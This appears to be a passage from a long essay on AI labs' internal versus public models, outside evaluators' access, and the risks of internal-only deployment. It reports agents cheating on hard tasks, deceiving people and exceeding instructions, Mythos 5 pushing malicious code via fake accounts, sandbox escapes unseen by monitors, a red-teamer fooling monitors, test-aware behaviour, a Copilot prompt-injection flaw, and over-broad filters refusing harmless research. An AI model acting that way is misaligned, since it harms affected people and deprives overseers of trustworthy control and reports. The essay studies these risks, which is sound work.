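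For studying alignment, giving ten thousand researchers API access may be better than Patel's rule. They could test the models that staff use. Ten thousand known people are also much easier to monitor than the whole public, and the company could read a sample of their conversations. But somebody has to choose the researchers, and a company might leave out its harshest critics. API access wouldn't show them how the model behaves with the permissions it has inside the company. Most people still wouldn't see the model for themselves, though ten thousand researchers free to publish would make its abilities hard to hide.

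annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a wait that needs no outside users. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. For a fixed number of days afterwards, staff could use that version only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, with an exception for emergencies such as stopping another model that was already causing harm. Training could continue in the meantime, partly because a ban would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing.

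| Proposal | What must happen first | Who can examine the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 60 to 90 days before use in capability research | Evaluators inside the company | The public may see nothing |
| Brinton | Public release before internal research use | Any customer | No minimum time in public |
| Patel | 90 days in public before the model helps build a successor | Any customer, with safeguards on | Rewards early release |
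| annawang | 10 to 90 days of safety testing before other internal use | Mainly the developer | Depends on the developer's own tests |
| Kokotajlo | Nothing; outside access accompanies internal use | At least 10,000 researchers | Does not delay risky use |

The proposals from annawang and Kokotajlo would work well together. The fingerprint would let an auditor confirm that researchers had the same weights as the staff, and the testing period would give the researchers time to examine the model before anyone relied on it. Combining the proposals would avoid most of the misuse and distillation that a public release allows, without rewarding a company for shipping early. But most people, including those whose jobs the model might affect, would still depend on what the researchers chose to publish.

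## How far public models lag behind internal ones

The importance of staff getting a model first depends on how far ahead of the public it puts them. One measure of this lead is the calendar gap, the time between a company's first internal use of a model and its general release. Another is the capability gap, which is how much stronger the best internal model is than the best public one on a given day. When progress speeds up, the calendar gap can shrink while the capability gap grows.

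### The dates companies disclose

Companies announce the day a model goes on sale, but they rarely say when their staff began using it.

| Model | First internal use | General release | Calendar gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About September 2022 | March 2023 | About six months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | None, but Fable 5, of the same class, came out on 9 June | 105 days to Fable 5 |
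| Claude Fable 5 | Unknown | 9 June 2026 | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unknown, but before 26 June 2026 | July 2026 | At least 12 days |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Unknown, but by August 2026 | None planned as of August | Open-ended |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Unknown | November 2026 | Unknown |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Unknown | By November 2026 | Unknown |
| OpenAI's next model | Unknown, but by 22 November 2026 | None by the end of November | Open-ended |

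Mythos Preview is the only 2026 model for which the start of internal use is known. The gap is measured to the public release of a different model, Fable, on 9 June, so the 105 days are how long Anthropic's staff had this level of ability before the public did. Project Glasswing's partners also lacked it for the first 42 days. Fable's release did not close the gap in biology and hacking, because Fable passed those requests to an older model.

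In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) guesses from the labels on an OpenAI chart that GPT-6.2 Astra came five or six months after a model from about March 2026. That would put the end of Astra's pretraining in August or September, two or three months before it went on sale.

None of this suggests that the delay before public release has grown since GPT-4. But the comparison leaves out models that never go on sale, such as Model 2. If companies released some models quickly and never released others, the average delay among released models would be short no matter how capable the unreleased ones were.

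### From months to capability

If some measure of capability doubles every D months, and public models follow the same path as internal ones L months later, internal models lead by a factor of 2^(L/D). With a four-month lag, that factor is about 1.4 if capability doubles every eight months, 2 if it doubles every four, and 4 if it doubles every two.

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure that grows in this way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR gives each model a set of tasks, fits a curve to its success rate against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

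In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. It gives a doubling time of four months, close to the 131-day estimate.

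If a public model lags the internal one by 105 days, the internal model has a 1.7-fold lead at a doubling time of 131 days and a 2.3-fold lead at 89 days. GPT-4's six-month lag, at the older doubling time of 196 days, gives a 1.9-fold lead. The lag was about two-fifths shorter in 2026 than in 2023, but faster progress had roughly cancelled the difference. This comparison rests on only two cases.

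These figures apply on the day of a release. If a company releases a model every 75 days and each is 105 days old at release, the public's model is 180 days behind just before the next one. At the 131-day rate, the company's lead would grow from a factor of 1.7 to 2.6, then fall back on release day. Any single figure for the gap therefore depends on when in the release cycle someone measures it.

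Time horizon estimates have wide margins of error. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. The top of that range is more than two doublings above the bottom, or about nine months of progress at the 131-day rate. Testing two models on the same tasks gives a more precise comparison, but METR's regular results cover public models. In May 2026, when only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview, METR published a horizon for an early version of the model but warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. It had measured how long humans took on only five of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and relied on estimates for the rest.

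Doubling a model's time horizon doesn't make it twice as useful. The original tasks for measuring time horizons come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers. The human experts whose completion times set the length of each task started without background knowledge, as a new employee would. When METR asked models in November to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. A company whose internal model has twice the time horizon of the public one may therefore be well ahead in debugging but hardly ahead in choosing what to research.

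Even within software, the lead would vary by task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A stronger internal model might be no better at tasks the public model already does reliably, but able to do some that the public model cannot do at all. The safety concern is whether any of those additional tasks are dangerous, which cannot be determined from an average.

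### Unreleased models on the same scale as public ones

A direct comparison of public and internal models would be better than an estimate from dates, and two charts from November 2026 come close to one. The first is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It uses a variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and it includes several unreleased Anthropic models.

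Two of these, labelled Model 2 and Model 3 Early, have the same dates as public models. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), also on LessWrong, calculates that they differ from those public models by 1.6 to 1.7 points. That is three weeks of progress at the chart's recent trend of 29 points a year, or about six weeks at half that pace.

If this Model 2 is the one Anthropic disclosed in August, then a model "stronger than anything on sale" was only slightly stronger, at least on benchmarks. But dprkay assumes from the matching dates that each pair came from the same pretraining. If so, each pair is two versions of one model, which should perform similarly. Model 3 Early may even have been the weaker of its pair, as its name suggests. The chart also may not include the best model Anthropic had in October.

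METR saw much more than it could publish. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it did not want to help other developers. METR was free to state its overall conclusions about risk, but without that evidence outsiders cannot redo the analysis.

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had up to October 2025. The true factor could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration, with some uncertainty, to AI doing AI research. If that is right, better models will keep speeding up progress, and a constant delay before release will leave public models further and further behind internal ones.

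nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, offers another explanation. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, long before AI agents could have done much of the research. Anthropic's acceleration came in late 2025 and was about the same size. It may have been the same one-off gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its attempts at tasks, arriving a year later. In that case the capability gap would have roughly doubled once, for a given delay, and would not keep growing for this reason.

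The other chart comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss on a sample of its own code. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and a lower loss means better predictions. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the record would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

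*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra and Denain, 2026), fitted a trend to the 13 models OpenAI had listed. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, a three-month delay in 2026 covers as much pretraining progress as 21 months did before. The chart also includes an unreleased model, which METR left out of its fit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes a further gap between GPT-6.2 and this model, on top of a huge improvement since GPT-5.2.

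The 21-month figure does not mean that the public is 21 months behind. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which produced much of the progress in those years. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and published the company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki's.

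The sharp bend in OpenAI's loss does not appear in ECI or in METR's own capability index. To explain the mismatch, METR hypothesized in December that models may differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). gw's simpler explanation for the bend itself is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve shows OpenAI catching up, and extending it into 2027 would exaggerate the future gap.

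### Proofs and research tasks

Some unreleased models have become known through their results. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, AI Frontiers reported that the company also had a model that could reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that it did not intend to release this model for months. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reports that on 16 October 2026 an internal Claude model found a new algorithm for 3-SAT, a central problem in logic, with no human input. The algorithm refuted a hypothesis on which computer scientists had built many other results. In December, GeekRadar reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology.

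These proofs show what internal models can do, but not how far public models lag behind them. To measure that gap, someone would have to give a public model the same problem, with as much computing time and as many attempts. An "internal" model may also be one that is about to go on sale. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 within a month of the 3-SAT result, so an early version of that model could have found the algorithm.

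OpenAI has published more systematic figures on its own research. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), by September the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs finished models.

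The doubling in seven months shows that models are becoming more useful inside the company. It doesn't isolate the effect of having a better model than the public, since staff may also have written better instructions or given the agents better tools. Staff can also use far more computing power than most customers. Udinmwen reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day. Even if OpenAI released every model on the day it finished training, few outsiders could afford to use one on that scale.

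### Reasons to release and reasons to wait

The most obvious reason to release a model is revenue, which helps pay for the chips that train the next one. Users also find faults that testers miss. Competition may matter most, because a company's lead over its rivals limits how long it can hold back a model. If its best internal model is three months ahead of anything its rivals sell, but its public model is four months behind the internal one, customers can get something better elsewhere. Amodei puts the leading US companies no more than a few months apart, so each is under pressure to keep the gap between its internal and public models to about that size.

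This pressure weakens if one company pulls well ahead, because it can then sell an old model that still beats its rivals' new ones. It also weakens if all the leading companies hold back their new models, whether by agreement or because they fear the same government.

Companies have a reason to hold back models that speed up their own research. AI Frontiers asked in 2025 why a company would give such tools to competitors, and noted that Google already had a staff-only coding assistant trained on its own data. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code with Mythos, and four of the 18 who answered a survey thought that Mythos Preview could replace a junior researcher after three months of work on the software around it. METR (2026) warned that such figures are hard to translate into research productivity. But even if the figures are too high, they can persuade executives that a model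 gives their company a research advantage, which would make them less willing to share it.

Copying by rivals and the fear of a political reaction, which Patel describes, add to this reluctance. That fear became more reasonable in June 2026, when officials acted against models that Anthropic had released but not against the ones it used internally.

Safeguards also take time, which could widen the capability gap even if a company wanted to release everything. Suppose the filters for a new model always take six weeks to build and test. If capability doubles every eight months, internal models improve by a factor of about 1.1 in that time. If it doubles every two months, they improve by a factor of about 1.6. Companies can use AI to build filters faster, but some of the work, such as waiting for outside testers to report, is harder to speed up.

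For most of 2026 the reasons to release won, and both Anthropic and OpenAI kept putting new models on sale.

### Anthropic's pause on general release

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The decision is consistent with Mills's earlier report of doubts among employees about releasing the strongest internal models. It also has a commercial cost, and Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

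If the release pause added 90 days to last spring's 105-day lag, the internal lead would rise from a factor of 1.7 to 2.8 with a doubling time of 131 days, and from 2.3 to 4.6 with a doubling time of 89 days. A pause of several months would widen the gap far more than Anthropic's steps to slow its internal work would narrow it, since Lifland estimates that those steps would delay progress by only days or weeks.

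The gap may widen less across the industry as a whole. OpenAI and Google can keep releasing models, and if one overtakes Fable 5.2, the public will have a model closer to Anthropic's internal best without a new release from Anthropic. Anthropic would also lose customers and face pressure to end the pause. For now, the pause lasts until Anthropic judges its own filters good enough, so nobody outside the company can predict how far behind its public models will fall.

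## What outside testers find before release

While Anthropic's pause on general release lasts, outside evaluators will be among the few people besides its staff and approved customers who can examine its newest models. Such testing is one of the better arguments for staged access, because a company that delays a release can let independent experts look for faults, and can fix them before criminals or careless users find them. How well this works depends on what the company lets the experts see, and for how long.

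### What testers need

Testers have been getting less time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some had only days, instead of weeks, to study a model before release. They often share one connection to the model with other testers, and the company caps its use, so a large test may not finish before launch. Good tests are also expensive to build. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked for a harder cybersecurity test using serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive said a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them.

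The kind of access testers get matters as much as the time they have. Through an ordinary API, they see only the model's answers, with the safeguards on. That is enough to test the filters, but a helpful-only version is a better guide to what the model could do for someone who got past them. The reasoning text a model writes before it answers can show that it cheated or misunderstood the task. Activity inside the network sometimes reveals things missing from that text. Testers also need company documents to learn which systems staff let the model use and what the monitors cover, because they can't find this out by prompting the model.

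AI companies don't all give outside evaluators the same access. One commenter on *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 forum essay, pointed out that OpenAI had given METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards. Another wrote that Apollo Research had no such access to Fable 5, whose filters blocked some questions about AI research. Someone from METR added that always having to test through those filters would harm its measurements of AI research ability. A low score could then result from the filter rather than from the model's lack of ability.

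Testers need skilled staff as well. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR, at least, can afford to hire. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

None of this helps if the company ignores the results, since neither METR nor UK AISI can delay a launch.

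### What deeper access costs in security

Companies have real reasons to limit what testers see. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set out those reasons in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for a task force at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They drew on 39 experts, including some from AI companies, and Google supported the project. Their Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each form of access to a closed model would help bring about various kinds of security failure. A high rating means the failure would be much harder to bring about without that access.

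| What testers get | What they can do with it | Risks with a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to their queries | Measure skills and attack safeguards | Jailbreaks |
| Permission to read the internals, including weights | Study how the model reaches its answers | Theft of the model; accidental leaks |
| Permission to change the internals | Retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities | Tampering; jailbreaks; use in real attacks; access that outlasts the test |
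| Training data | Trace behaviour to its source | Copying of the developer's methods; accidental leaks |
| The developer's test data and results | Check the developer's claims | Accidental leaks |
| Connected tools and systems | Test the model as an agent | Access that outlasts the test |
| Computing infrastructure | Check how the company runs the model | Stolen logins; access that outlasts the test |

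Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model the riskiest form of access, and queries and test results the least risky overall, though a rival could still train a copy of the model on its answers to queries. They also rate jailbreaks as high risk. Companies want testers to find jailbreaks, but a tester's notes could leak before the company has fixed the problem.

The ratings are expert judgements, and some of the threats are still hypothetical, but leaks have happened. In February 2023 Meta sent LLaMA, a model under development, to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The evaluator METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

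Many of the task force's remedies are ordinary security practices, such as automatically expiring logins, staff vetting, and records of each session. To protect the weights, it suggests having testers work in secure environments that they cannot export anything from. A company can then give testers deep access without sending its model anywhere, though small research groups may struggle to meet the security conditions.

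### Faults that testers found in time

Early testing has worked best on safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave UK AISI and CAISI, the US government's testing body, non-public versions of their safety filters. The government testers attacked the filters and found several kinds of weakness, and the companies used the results to strengthen the filters. This work suits early access because testers can tell whether a harmful answer gets through, the company can fix the weakness, and the testers can try again before any customer has the model. Each repair improved the filters, though the testers can't say how many weaknesses they missed.

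In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their best internal models, the models' full reasoning text, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored those models.

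METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three, but only for a small deployment. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. The agents could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but they were much worse at strategy and stealth. Wiblin (2026), a podcaster who covered the report, gives an example in which Claude Opus 4.7 had four days and $5,000 to make as much money as possible and earned nothing in any of four runs.

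Most of the evidence about agents' motives came from cheating. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. METR found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish hard tasks or appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power. If an agent did start a rogue deployment, the most likely reason was therefore to get extra computing power for its task.

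To assess opportunity, METR could draw on the three weeks its researcher David Rein spent attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. Acting as a hostile model, Rein disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort. Anthropic fixed weaknesses as he found them, one within a day, according to Wiblin, though Rein suspected that 5 to 20 basic ones remained. But METR judged that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes and planning, as they can for a model that writes out its reasoning. In October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI also found new weaknesses.

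These are the strongest results that outside testers have published, and no company had to postpone a release to get them. METR designed its four-company assessment to be repeated at intervals, regardless of what the companies were releasing, and considers this much more promising for assessing misalignment than checking each model at release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, likewise argued in July that release is "no longer the important barrier for harm". The case for giving outside testers early access is therefore stronger than the case for delaying public release while they test.

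### Testing on the developer's terms

Almost all of this work depends on the companies' consent. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to giving outside evaluators sufficient access, but elsewhere testers mostly rely on goodwill. A third party can also interfere, as the White House did in September when it briefly asked companies to keep models from UK AISI. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies share private models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks this is why testing windows are short and access is limited.

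METR has been unusually frank about how it handled the problem in its four-company assessment. Any company could drop out silently until it approved the use of its private information, so the public would not have known if one had left over an embarrassing result. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid enough nor important enough to include. METR stands by its conclusions, and all four companies stayed, but readers can't tell how a company that expected a bad result would have behaved.

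METR's terms have improved over the year, but not all of its reviews follow the newest ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked on *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under an older agreement, while six of their METR colleagues were starting work in Anthropic's offices. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) describes the terms for those six.

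| METR's work | What METR could see | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company assessment, published May 2026 | Internal models, reasoning text and private information | No veto; each company could remove its own private information |
| Review by Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
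| Team inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team can see | No veto; Anthropic can require some redactions |

Anthropic compares the team in its offices to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Bank examiners have more power, because the bank can't ask them to leave and their regulator can order changes. But evaluators on site can still learn things they couldn't learn from tests. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that they can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it, and talk to staff directly. By mid-October OpenAI had not announced a plan for such evaluators, although Altman had supported the idea.

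Money is another difficulty. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work and refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. Anthropic does pay Accenture, the consulting firm it also chose as an evaluator. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has some interest in a good result. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic lists independence among the things evaluators need. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

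### Models that suspect a test

Even a well-funded tester with full access has trouble evaluating a model that recognises tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the institute's pre-release testing. In 96% of cases, the version of Mythos 5.2 it tested considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developers intend.

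A test predicts behaviour in real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Suspicion weakens that prediction if it is more common in tests than in real use and changes what the model does. The 96% figure covers only tests. If Mythos 5.2 were just as suspicious during ordinary work, its test results could still be a fair guide.

There is evidence that models choose differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines figures from Anthropic's system card. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where the model treated a situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. It found strong signs of this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the model behaved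 better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without this, outsiders don't know how far to discount a good score.

A clean test result could be much weaker evidence if the model often suspected it was being tested. If a tester runs a model 1,000 times and sees no bad behaviour, the usual statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.3%. But if the model wrote in 960 of those runs that it might be in a test, only the other 40 show how it behaves without that suspicion, and 40 clean runs support a limit of only about 7%. Even that limit is optimistic, because the model may have suspected a test in some of the 40 without writing it down.

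Good results are therefore weak evidence on their own. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. This is reassuring about obvious sabotage, but much less so about a model that would sabotage research only when it was sure the research was real.

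Bad results are easier to interpret, though suspicion complicates them too. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with the usual cyber safeguards off and open internet access. The model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

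In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise to find out why. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems, though Mythos 5 was the worst. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to believe nothing is real. This is sound advice, because a model that wrongly decides it is in a simulation could make the same mistake in real use.

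Newer models have behaved better, but nobody is sure why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree over whether the models are better trained or more aware of being tested. Both are among the best-informed organisations on the subject, and both had studied the same incident.

The incident also shows that a tester's finding may change little. Anthropic's partners had received Mythos 5 in June, so people were already using the model when the institute found the problem. The institute published its first report on 4 August, and Anthropic widened access to Mythos 5 through Claude Security the same month. Anthropic alone made that decision, which may have been reasonable because Claude Security gives users only finished results.

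UK AISI had more disruption. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned its exercises. It resumed most of its testing only around the start of October. Even if Anthropic had submitted Mythos 5.1 in September, the institute could not have run its full set of tests for most of that month. OpenAI had a similar accident in July, when its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during safety testing. Testing dangerous skills realistically can be dangerous, but weaker tests reveal less about what a model can do.

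Findings also go out of date. METR's conclusions in the spring rested partly on the best models needing to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, which meant monitors could read it. By December this was less true. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that in UK AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The previous best result was on problems that would take about six minutes.

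The same tests measured how often models could break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of runs. In the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, or about 16% of all runs. Earlier models had succeeded in fewer than 15% of their attempts. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that some of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening faster than they expected. An assessment that was right in March may therefore be a poor guide to the models of December.

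### What wide release finds

Selected testers usually examine a model, while the public uses it inside products and for purposes that no tester thought of. In early 2025, researchers at Aim Security Labs found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI office assistant already on the market. Hurel and colleagues describe how an attacker could have emailed hidden instructions to make the assistant leak private files. The flaw came from how the product handled outside messages, so testers with access only to the underlying model would probably have missed it. The researchers were independent and did not need to be on anyone's list of approved testers.

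Wide release also reveals safeguards that block too much. Testers trying to get dangerous answers from a model have little reason to notice when it refuses a harmless request. After Fable 5 came out, a researcher at Forethought, which studies how advanced AI could affect society, wrote in the comments on *Model access for third-parties* that the model often refused to help with strategy papers. Others reported that filters against hacking had become a serious obstacle to their research on keeping AI systems under control. Anthropic knew its filters were too broad, but users could tell it which work the filters were stopping.

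Attackers can also look for faults in a public model, and they don't report what they find. A few weeks of private testing are therefore more valuable than reports from a large number of public users when a weakness could help someone make a pathogen. But any group of testers will probably be too small or too similar to find flaws that depend on an unusual combination of tools, documents and habits. A company that wants to find both kinds of flaw needs to test privately first and keep collecting reports after release.

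### Equal access for outside researchers

*Model access for third-parties* argues that safety researchers outside the companies should be able to use the same models as those inside. It focuses more on who gets help from AI than on finding faults in the models. If the best models greatly speed up research, outsiders working with older ones will fall behind, however many of them there are. The essay predicts that public models will lag three to six months behind internal ones, and argues that closing this gap could be worth more than increasing the staff of outside organisations tenfold.

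The essay's numbers come from a model by the AI Futures Project. In one scenario for February 2029, AI makes software research inside the leading company 84 times as fast. Outsiders with three-month-old models work nine times as fast as they would without AI, and those with six-month-old models work only 3.3 times as fast. According to the essay, these figures probably overstate the difference, since much outside work isn't software research. They are also forecasts about conditions that nobody has seen, though a fixed delay does put outsiders further behind as progress speeds up.

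Besides delay, the barriers the essay lists are models that are never released, filters, high prices and usage limits, and having no way to train a model for special tasks. The essay predicted that filters would not matter much, but the complaints about Fable 5 call that into question. One commenter added that studying a model requires different access from using it as an assistant. A researcher who wants to know why a model deceives people needs to retrain it or look at its internals, and the RUSI task force considers both kinds of access risky.

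The same commenter thinks the extra risk would be small if only about a fifth as many outsiders as employees had access. This is plausible if the outside researchers accept security checks similar to those for employees, because a company already has to guard against dishonest employees. Deciding who should qualify is harder. The essay lists candidates ranging from METR and UK AISI to grant-makers, forecasters and university labs, but says that three to five organisations might provide most of the benefit.

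Outside researchers also disagree about how hard to push companies for access. Some commenters thought that evaluators with special access should keep quiet about it, so that companies would not get a stream of similar requests. Others replied that companies can easily refuse, and that evaluators' silence makes it harder to see who lacks access. The second group has the better argument, since a company under no pressure has little reason to extend access beyond the people it already trusts. The six METR staff at Anthropic now have access close to an employee's so that they can assess Anthropic's risks, while a university lab trying to make models more honest still has to use whatever models the company sells.

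## Whether keeping a model inside the company makes it safer

The models that companies sell may soon fall further behind the ones they keep. On 24 November 2026, Mills reported for Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal or stop training new ones. Mills's sources described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and, in internal tests, difficult or even impossible to contain or control. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, but others were not convinced.

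The two proposals respond to different fears. Keeping a model inside the company could be enough if the danger is what outsiders would do with it. But one researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and a model like that could still trick the company's own staff if it were kept inside.

### The case for internal use only

A company that keeps a model to itself knows who all its users are. It can watch them closely, change the rules overnight without breaking a customer's product, and switch the model off if something goes wrong. Rivals can't train their own models on its answers because they never see them. After a release, the company can't take back dangerous instructions that a stranger has already copied.

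The public could still get some of the benefits if the strongest models stayed inside the companies. In one version of the idea that Mills describes, outsiders would get products built on those models for business, science and mathematics. A drug company, for example, might receive a list of promising molecules but be unable to instruct the model itself. Anthropic already does something similar for software with Claude Security.

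Internal use can also reveal faults before customers encounter them. According to thezvi, OpenAI gave staff limited, monitored use of a model and saw behaviour that its evaluations had missed. The company paused the internal deployment while it built new safeguards. In July, after its models had attacked real systems during tests, Anthropic said it tests a model before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of", PBS reported.

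Anthropic does not think that keeping a model internal makes it safe. Its spokesperson told Mills that the company's responsibility starts in training and extends to its own use of models.

### Which risks a release adds

| Risk | What a release adds | What remains if only staff use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by strangers | Nearly all of it | Strangers who steal the weights or an employee's login |
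| Theft of the weights | Copies on more servers, and publicity about what the model can do | A valuable target on the company's own machines |
| Misuse by insiders | Very little | Staff who often have fewer filters than customers |
| A model acting against instructions | Many more users, tasks and connected products | Agents with wide permissions inside the company |
| Flaws passed on to successors | Very little | A model that helps to train and grade the next one |

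Secrecy gives some protection against theft, as METR acknowledged in 2025, because thieves are less likely to target a model they don't know exists. But a leak revealed Claude Mythos Preview a month after Anthropic's staff began using it widely, and a government with spies inside a company could learn about a model without a leak.

The risk of insider misuse depends more on how many people inside the company can use a model than on when it is released. Use by fifty researchers is easier to supervise than use by every employee and contractor. Anthropic's biology filters were off for about 50,000 contractors for most of a year, so "internal" use can involve more people than the customer base of some products.

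### What models have done before release

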